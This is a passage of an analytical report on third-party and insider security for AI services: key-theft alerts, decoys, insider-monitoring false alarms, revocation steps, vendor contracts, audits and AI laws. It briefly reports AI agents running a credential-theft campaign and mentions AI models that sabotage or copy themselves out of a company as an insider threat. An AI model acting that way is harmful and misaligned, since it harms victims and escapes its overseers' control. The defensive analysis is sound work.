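Alerts on a vendor's account work best when they flag activity the vendor has no reason to carry out, even if it seems harmless. Wiz traced two stolen keys that were normally used from the breached platform's servers. The thief's first test was a single call from a home internet connection. An alert for any new address could have caught it days before the heavy use began.

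The alert has to compare each address with a short list of expected ones, because a list of known bad addresses goes out of date almost immediately. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign run by AI agents that changed address for almost every request and used more than 220 addresses against one target. A company can also block unexpected addresses. Okta says such restrictions helped protect it from the 2025 thefts through Drift, which affected more than 700 organisations, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

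Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests deliberately kept too small to set off the victim's alerts. A volume alert misses these requests, but a three-word prompt is suspicious if the key is normally used to send long conversations for grading.

The first use of a model or region is another good signal, because most programs call the same one or two models every day. Read and McCarthy saw someone send one call to each of a long list of models from different developers before the heavy use of the first key. A few hours after those calls, a program checked the account's usage limits, and the heavy use began 22 seconds later. An alert on the unfamiliar models would have given a person time to act, but only an automatic block could have responded to the usage-limit check within those 22 seconds.

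Spending alerts catch misuse that the other signals miss, though often late. Unit 42 points out that many providers total and bill usage in cycles, so a victim may not learn of a theft until the thief has used a great deal. METR, the non-profit whose stolen key was used for three weeks, was accustomed to odd errors and rate limits, and not all its staff could see on its dashboard which requests had hit those limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

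At a help desk, the warning sign is a password reset soon followed by a new MFA device or phone number, the pattern Clorox alleges. Either change is ordinary on its own, and an employee who has really lost a phone may need both. If 500 of the insurer's 5,000 employees get locked out each year, that is about ten a week, few enough for somebody to check every case with the employee's manager.

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but that no program uses, so any attempt to use it is almost certainly theft or snooping. The insurer could store a different decoy with each supplier, beside its real key. An alert would then also show which supplier lost the keys, which is often unclear when a real key is stolen. The thief who tested Wiz's two keys was trying others in the same sweep, so a decoy stored with them would probably have raised the alarm just as fast. Decoys won't catch a thief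 who takes only one known key. To catch a bribed support agent, the insurer could create a fictitious policyholder whose file nobody has a reason to open.

Public evidence is better for decoy systems than for decoy keys. Amazon runs a network of decoy systems, and Cybernews reports that the network helped Amazon disrupt a month-long campaign of key theft on 5 November 2026.

### Which records the customer holds

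Alerts can only be based on records that someone keeps, and the customer often doesn't have the records needed. These are typical arrangements for the insurer.

| Event | What the insurer can see | What only the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's program reads the insurer's storage | Time, files and network address | Which person or program at the vendor sent the request |
| Somebody uses the insurer's AI key | Usage and spending, in whatever detail the model provider offers | The provider's full record of each request |
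| Somebody reads a key stored on a hosting platform | Usually nothing | Which account decrypted the key, and when |
| Somebody copies conversations that a vendor has stored | Nothing | Which files left, if the vendor logs it |
| An outsourced agent resets an account | The reset and any new device | The recording of the call |

Uber owned the storage area that the intruders entered, so it could investigate for itself and established what had happened within four days of Fireworks' warning. Notion's stolen transcripts were on Fireworks' machines, so Notion had to wait for Fireworks to work out which ones the intruders had reached.

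### When most alerts are wrong

False alerts about people can do more harm than false alerts about keys or programs, and because misconduct is rare, most alerts about people are false. Suppose 5 of an outsourcer's 5,000 staff are misusing their access, and a monitoring system flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 55 people, of whom about 50 would have done nothing wrong.

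True alerts: 5 × 0.95 ≈ 5

False alerts: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Share of alerts that are right: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 49.95) ≈ 9%

So about ten honest people come under suspicion for every guilty one. Catching all five insiders would hardly raise the share of suspects who are guilty. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half, so an employer should focus on reducing false alarms. The 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate are assumptions, and probably generous ones. Employers can't easily measure either rate because they have few confirmed insiders to test against and never learn about those they missed.

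The false alarms also accumulate. If the system ran every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11% of honest staff at least once over a year, or nearly 570 people. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who work nights or handle unusual cases.

An alert therefore justifies checking more records, but not accusing anyone. A reviewer could compare the accounts an agent opened with the support tickets assigned to that agent. If this check confirmed 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the false alarms, about four guilty people and two or three honest ones would remain. Roughly 63% of those still under suspicion would be guilty, and interviews would then make sense. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. An agent who sells only the records of customers she is helping would pass the second check.

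The ticket comparison also protects privacy because it uses only work records. The insurer can run it on agent numbers and ask the outsourcer for a name only when the second check also finds a problem. Reading employees' private messages or filming them at home would expose far more about thousands of innocent people and add new sources of false alarms.

Monitoring can also damage trust, which makes employees less likely to report problems. An employee who has just given a password to a fake IT caller can raise the alarm sooner than any software, but she is less likely to do so if she thinks her employer already suspects her. Even when an alert correctly identifies someone, a criminal may have deceived or threatened that person. While an employer investigates, it can suspend the employee's access to bulk records but keep paying them, as it would for someone who reports a threat. It should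 tell staff what it records, though it can keep the exact alert thresholds secret so that insiders can't stay just below them.

### Cutting off access, in order

Suppose the insurer learns that an intruder has taken over the account of the engineer who maintains its claims assistant. Changing her password stops only new sign-ins that need the password. By then the intruder may have a session token, a passkey registered on the account, an API key created from it, and an OAuth grant to an outside application. Some services end open sessions when a password changes, but keys and grants commonly keep working.

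A fuller response goes in this order:

1. Revoke sessions and keys. The insurer suspends the account, ends its open sessions, removes unfamiliar passkeys and devices, and cancels the API keys that the intruder created or may have copied.
2. Disable grants. It withdraws every OAuth permission connected to the account, including those for applications that seem unrelated.
3. Replace secrets. It issues new versions of every password, key and certificate that the account could read, and updates the programs that use them.
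4. Check for alteration. It looks for new accounts and permissions, and compares the system prompt, model routing and code with approved copies.
5. Restore from a trusted version. It rebuilds anything altered or doubtful from a copy made before the intruder arrived, with the new secrets in place.

Replacing the secrets comes third because an intruder who is still signed in can read the new ones as soon as the insurer stores them. Cancelling the assistant's key takes the assistant offline until a new key is in place, so the insurer should prepare a spare in advance and keep it somewhere the intruder could not have looked. The insurer also needs to save its logs before it wipes any machine, or it may never find out what the intruder took.

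The Drift thefts show why the second step has to be broad. Salesloft's first alert, on 20 August 2025, told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. The thieves had also taken tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI. On 28 August, Google advised cancelling every token connected to Drift, according to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025). A customer who promptly followed the first alert could have left the other connections open for eight days.

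Intruders also prepare for losing their first credential. Google's investigators found backdoor accounts, one of them disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. TechRadar reports that another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts. A list of current accounts would have missed most of them, so the insurer would need the log of every account created. In a case investigated by the security firm Sysdig, an intruder with a leaked Amazon key gained full administrator rights in under ten minutes, then created new keys and spread the activity across 19 identities. The intruder also set up a public server that worked without any Amazon credentials, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. Cancelling the leaked key after that would have done very little to shut the intruder out.

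The intruder who broke into METR's exposed machine left a separate login key on it. If METR had only replaced the stolen API key and put the new one on the same machine, the intruder could have logged back in and stolen it too. METR instead revoked the researcher's access, replaced credentials, wiped the laptop and told the model's developer.

To choose a trusted version, the insurer has to know when the intruder arrived, which may be long before anyone noticed. The Drift thefts happened in August, but the intruder had been in Salesloft's code repository since March, so a copy from July could not have been trusted without further checks. If the insurer finds another backdoor, it has to start again from the first step.

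### How Notion learned what it had lost

A customer can follow this procedure properly only if it knows what the intruder accessed, and a supplier's first answer is often wrong. On 2 November 2026, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data. The first analysis suggested that it was synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data, which may have made that finding easier to believe.

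Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day anyway and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final list, which included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November. On 11 November it revoked keys to its own service that it had found in their messages, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026).

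The six days between the first notice and the confirmed list mattered most to users who had pasted passwords or keys into a chat. Notion could cancel only its own keys, so users had to replace the rest themselves, and they had no reason to until Notion contacted them. The full delay was longer, but it is unclear by how much, because Fireworks had detected one intrusion on 6 October and another on 24 October. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

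Fireworks' first public bulletin had likewise reported no evidence of losses, but the company confirmed losses a month later. "No evidence" on the third day may only mean that nobody has looked yet. Still, investigators can't know everything in the first week, and a supplier that waited for certainty would leave customers exposed for longer.

A supplier could instead begin by listing everything the stolen credentials could have reached and shorten the list as it learns more, much as Northflank did when it told customers to assume the worst. Many customers may then replace keys that nobody stole, but that extra work is far less harmful than an unnoticed theft can be.

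### Attackers' speed and defenders' speed

The 2026 cases allow a rough comparison, although the times measure different things.

| Case | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| First key traced by Wiz | Tested it within 30 minutes of the theft | Fixed the key more than five days after the theft |
| Uber's data at Fireworks | Reached it a day after Fireworks detected the breach | Uber cut the connection two days later, when Fireworks told it |
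| Cursor's marketplace | Served an altered extension to as many as 5,000 users | Removed it after 11 hours, told customers the next day |
| METR's API key | Used $600,000 of credits | Took three weeks to stop it |
| Anthropic's business systems | Cathedral's agents got in within 12 hours | Cut off access the same day |

Uber acted the day it heard, but most of the delay had come before then. The owners of Wiz's two keys had days to act before heavy use began, but companies shouldn't count on such a pause. In the campaign Amazon disrupted, AI agents graded each stolen credential by what it could reach, with little need to wait for a person.

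Once heavy use starts, waiting for a person to respond is expensive. The thief who supplied Jet Night cost one victim about $125,000 an hour, so an engineer who took 30 minutes to wake up and find the right key would have let through more than $60,000 of charges. Software can cancel a key within seconds, but it will sometimes cancel one that nobody is misusing. If it wrongly cancels the grading vendor's key, the insurer loses one night's grades, so an automatic cut-off is easy to justify. For the key behind the claims assistant, the insurer might instead let software slow the traffic and wake somebody who can decide whether to stop it.

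Outside help may also arrive late. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's incident-response team have tripled, and that demand is overwhelming responders across the industry. David advises companies to practise cutting off a vendor quickly. The insurer could cut off the grading vendor's access on a quiet morning, time the process and see what stops working. It may well find a program that nobody knew was using the vendor's key.

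## Contracts, audits and legal duties

If someone steals the grading vendor's key, the insurer's contract with the vendor determines how soon the vendor must report it, whether the insurer may cut off the vendor's access immediately, and who pays for the damage. Contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes, often at a multiple of its fees. A vendor that earns $50,000 a year could cause millions of dollars of damage and owe only a small part of it.

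### What Clorox claims, and where the case stands

Clorox's lawsuit accuses Cognizant of breach of contract, gross negligence, deliberately misrepresenting facts, and breaching the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. American courts read this covenant into contracts as a promise that neither side will deprive the other of the deal's benefits. Clorox also wants punitive damages and a jury trial, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*.

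In its complaint, Clorox calls Cognizant's conduct "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of care", as quoted by CISO2CISO. Courts are often unwilling to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so the claim may get Clorox past a liability cap. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), Cognizant warns investors in general terms that its contractual limits on liability for negligence may not be enforceable in every case.

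In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in Clorox's $380 million suit against Cognizant over login sharing but let most of the suit continue, so Clorox still has to prove its remaining claims (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

Cognizant's defence that it provided only a narrow help-desk service seems weak as an answer for how it handled the calls, since that service included resetting passwords for the right people. The defence is more persuasive on the amount of damages, because a help-desk provider can fairly question why it should pay for a factory shutdown that better internal defences at the client might have prevented.

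The contract dates from 2013, ten years before the attack. Marcus Burnside, a technology lawyer, argues in *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2025) that companies should judge such agreements by their likely total length and risk, because clients often renew them many times. Cognizant had told Clorox that it had put the new reset rules into practice, and Burnside asks whether Clorox had any way of checking this.

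### Victims who never signed a contract

Most people harmed through a vendor have no contract with it. PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, lost data on about 50 million people in December 2024. Plaintiffs allege that ShinyHunters got in with the stolen credentials of an employee at Movate, a PowerSchool contractor, and that PowerSchool did not require multi-factor authentication.

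Movate must face claims of negligence and of negligent hiring and supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). PowerSchool's majority owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, must also face the negligence claim. The plaintiffs say Bain pushed PowerSchool to cut its own IT staff and move the work to contractors abroad. Bain argued that only PowerSchool had any duty to protect the data from criminals. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026), the US District Court for the Southern District of California rejected that argument at this stage, reasoning that a breach was a foreseeable result of the alleged cuts.

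The court had to assume the allegations were true, so the order does not show that Bain or Movate did anything wrong. But if the reasoning holds up at trial, whoever sets a vendor's budget may share liability for intrusions that the vendor's staff allow.

### Why skipping a check can pay

Suppose an outsourcer handles 100,000 resets a year for one client, and a proper identity check adds $1 of staff time to each. Suppose also that skipping the checks raises the yearly chance of a break-in by one percentage point, and that a break-in would cost the client $380 million, the sum Clorox claims. The checks then cost $100,000 a year and prevent an expected annual loss of $3.8 million.

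The outsourcer, however, weighs the cost against its own share of the loss. The checks pay for themselves only if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the added chance of a break-in, *L* is what the outsourcer would have to pay, and *c* is the cost of the checks. With liability capped at $5 million, *p* × *L* is $50,000, so the outsourcer saves money by skipping them. It breaks even at a cap of $10 million. If the client also pays a $100,000 bonus for short calls, which the checks would forfeit, the break-even cap doubles to $20 million.

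Paying an outsourcer for each completed check helps, as long as the client can verify that the check took place. A higher price alone doesn't help, because the outsourcer keeps the money whether or not its agents ask any questions.

Even without a cap, a vendor with $2 million in assets can't pay more than that plus its insurance. Large vendors can pay, but they will charge for the risk or decline the work.

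### Contract terms that change behaviour

| Term | What it should specify | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reset procedure | Exact steps, in an annex the client can update without reopening the contract | Old contracts and vague duties |
| Test calls | Unannounced calls by the client, with a lower fee after failures | Vendors that report on their own compliance |
| Notice | Within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion, with everything it could have reached | Fireworks told Uber three days after detecting a breach |
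| Log access | Call recordings and records of who opened the client's data | Notion had to wait for Fireworks to identify the stolen transcripts |
| Subcontracting | The client's consent, and the same duties for the subcontractor | Access held by companies the client has never heard of |
| Cutting access | Suspension at any time, without a penalty | Delay while lawyers read the contract |

If agents skip the check on 5% of calls, 20 test calls have about a 64% chance of finding at least one lapse, and 60 have about a 95% chance. The agents must not be able to tell the tests from real calls.

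The period for notice should start when the vendor suspects an intrusion, because a vendor can take weeks to confirm one.

A vendor's promise not to keep data may offer little protection if nobody checks it. Notion found this when intruders took transcripts that, by its account, Fireworks had agreed not to keep. The insurer could test a similar promise by asking the vendor for a deletion record, or by sending an invented conversation and later asking the vendor to search for it.

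Small customers often can't get any of these terms. A cloud host with millions of customers offers a standard contract, which the insurer can only accept or decline. If the insurer accepts, it has to rely on measures it controls itself, such as limiting what each key can access and sending less data.

### What a SOC 2 report tests

Customers that can't inspect a supplier usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Security is the only compulsory category, but the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and accurately).

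A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The supplier describes its system and controls, and the auditor collects evidence on each control. For a help desk, the auditor might pick 25 resets from the year and look for a record of an identity check for each.

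If agents skipped the check on 1% of resets, a random sample of 25 resets would include none of these lapses about 78% of the time. The sample may also consist of tickets that show only that agents ticked a box marked "verified". An auditor would have to listen to the recordings to learn whether the agents asked anything.

The supplier also decides which systems the report covers. Research machines may fall outside it, and the second Fireworks intrusion came through such machines. A supplier can leave out its own suppliers (the "carve-out method"), so the insurer may need a separate report from each cloud host. Many reports list controls that the customer has to operate, such as telling the supplier when an employee leaves.

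A SOC 2 report is useful mainly to a customer that reads it. The auditor may have recorded failed tests or issued a qualified opinion, and a badge on the supplier's website would not show either.

### Whether questionnaires and certificates predict breaches

Some insurance data suggest that companies' answers to security questionnaires help predict incidents. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared such answers with the companies' insurance claims. Companies that reported hardening their systems, for example by switching off unneeded services, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident. Multi-factor authentication was associated with a much smaller reduction in risk, and only where companies applied it to all remote and administrator access.

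The British government says organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Neither comparison was randomised. A company that gets a certificate probably takes more care in other ways, so the certificate may identify careful companies without making anyone safer. Certificates would still help customers choose suppliers, but requiring every supplier to get one would reduce claims by less than 92%.

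The results may also transfer poorly to vendor questionnaires, because a vendor that admits a weakness to a customer risks losing the sale. A company applying for insurance has more reason to answer truthfully, since it risks losing its cover if it misleads the insurer. Requests for evidence, such as a list of accounts without MFA, are harder to answer falsely than yes-or-no questions.

### California's and New York's laws

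Three sets of rules deal directly with insiders at AI developers. They cover far less than the cases in the preceding sections.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies that train the largest models, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same size thresholds, for models with a link to New York |
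| EU code of practice | Voluntary, though the AI Act behind it already binds | Developers that signed it |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they stop "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That phrase covers employees, who are internal parties, and contractors, who must be one or the other.

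Delaney and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer violates the law if it doesn't publish a framework or doesn't follow the one it published. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic has decided that its security standard does not cover employees with access to the weights, which is probably compatible with SB 53 if Anthropic discloses it.

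The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a contractor copied a model's weights and sold them, the developer would apparently have nothing to report under that heading until someone was injured or killed. The law also does not treat giving outsiders a model as deployment if the developer does so mainly to let them develop or evaluate it. Access for labelling and testing contractors therefore does not trigger the public report that a new release requires.

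SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. They do not mention contractors' staff, who may be the first to notice a colleague selling access.

New York's law has almost the same text as California's. Both legislatures declare that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, this phrase is in the statement of intent, where it creates no duty. The laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that a similar Illinois law, also due at the start of 2027, will require independent audits.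 New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it could eventually fill some of these gaps.

Neither law covers an inference provider that only runs other companies' models, or an outsourcer that labels data. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application does not bring a business under the RAISE Act either. The hypothetical insurer is more likely to be subject to older, general laws, which currently matter more for vendors than those written for AI. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, and Crowell & Moring expects the state to enforce it alongside its AI laws (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The financial regulator's cybersecurity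 rules require insurers to assess their vendors and have a written policy on vendors' access.

### The European code

The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. In the passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, signatories must "protect against insider threats", including models that commit sabotage or copy themselves out of the company. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights.

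The code binds only developers that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. That infrastructure often belongs to a cloud host, in which case the developer can secure it only by contract. Companies that only host models or label data for a developer have no direct duty under the code.

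### The American accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

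Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before they know what the auditors will measure. The standards will determine whether the accord affects vendor-side access. If the auditors examine only the companies' own employees and offices, they will miss labelling platforms, test environments and help desks run by third parties.

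### Whether rules should be mandatory

Companies underinvest in security when other people bear much of the loss. Fireworks lost customers over its breach, but the thieves also took the licences of Uber drivers, who had never chosen Fireworks. Other people bear an even larger share of the loss when model weights are stolen, because a thief could use the model to harm people with no connection to its developer. Lawsuits shift only some of the loss back to the company responsible, since a small vendor can't pay for a large disaster and a victim may never learn which supplier leaked the data.

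Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that no single company can justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked such public-private partnerships sixth in importance and audit protocols seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and could profit from these recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

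Opponents of mandatory rules point first to cost, which falls hardest on small companies. A $200,000 audit takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales and 10% of the revenue of one with $2 million. If small suppliers leave the market, more customers will depend on the few that remain, and one breach will affect more of them. The revenue threshold in the state laws spares small companies this cost, but it also exempts companies that hold thousands of customers' keys.

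The second objection is that companies will do only what the rule lists. If a 2023 regulation had required help desks to ask for a username and a manager's name, it would have looked strict, but an impostor with a staff directory could have passed the check. Rules can also be too vague. Governor Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it.

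Disclosure rules create a risk, because a detailed public account of insider controls would help a dishonest insider. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving that material to regulators in a confidential annex.

These objections apply much less to a duty to warn customers quickly. Such a duty costs a small supplier little and does not go out of date when attackers change their methods, and the supplier is often the only one who knows a customer needs to act. The case for a long list of compulsory controls is weaker until someone shows which controls prevent breaches at vendors.
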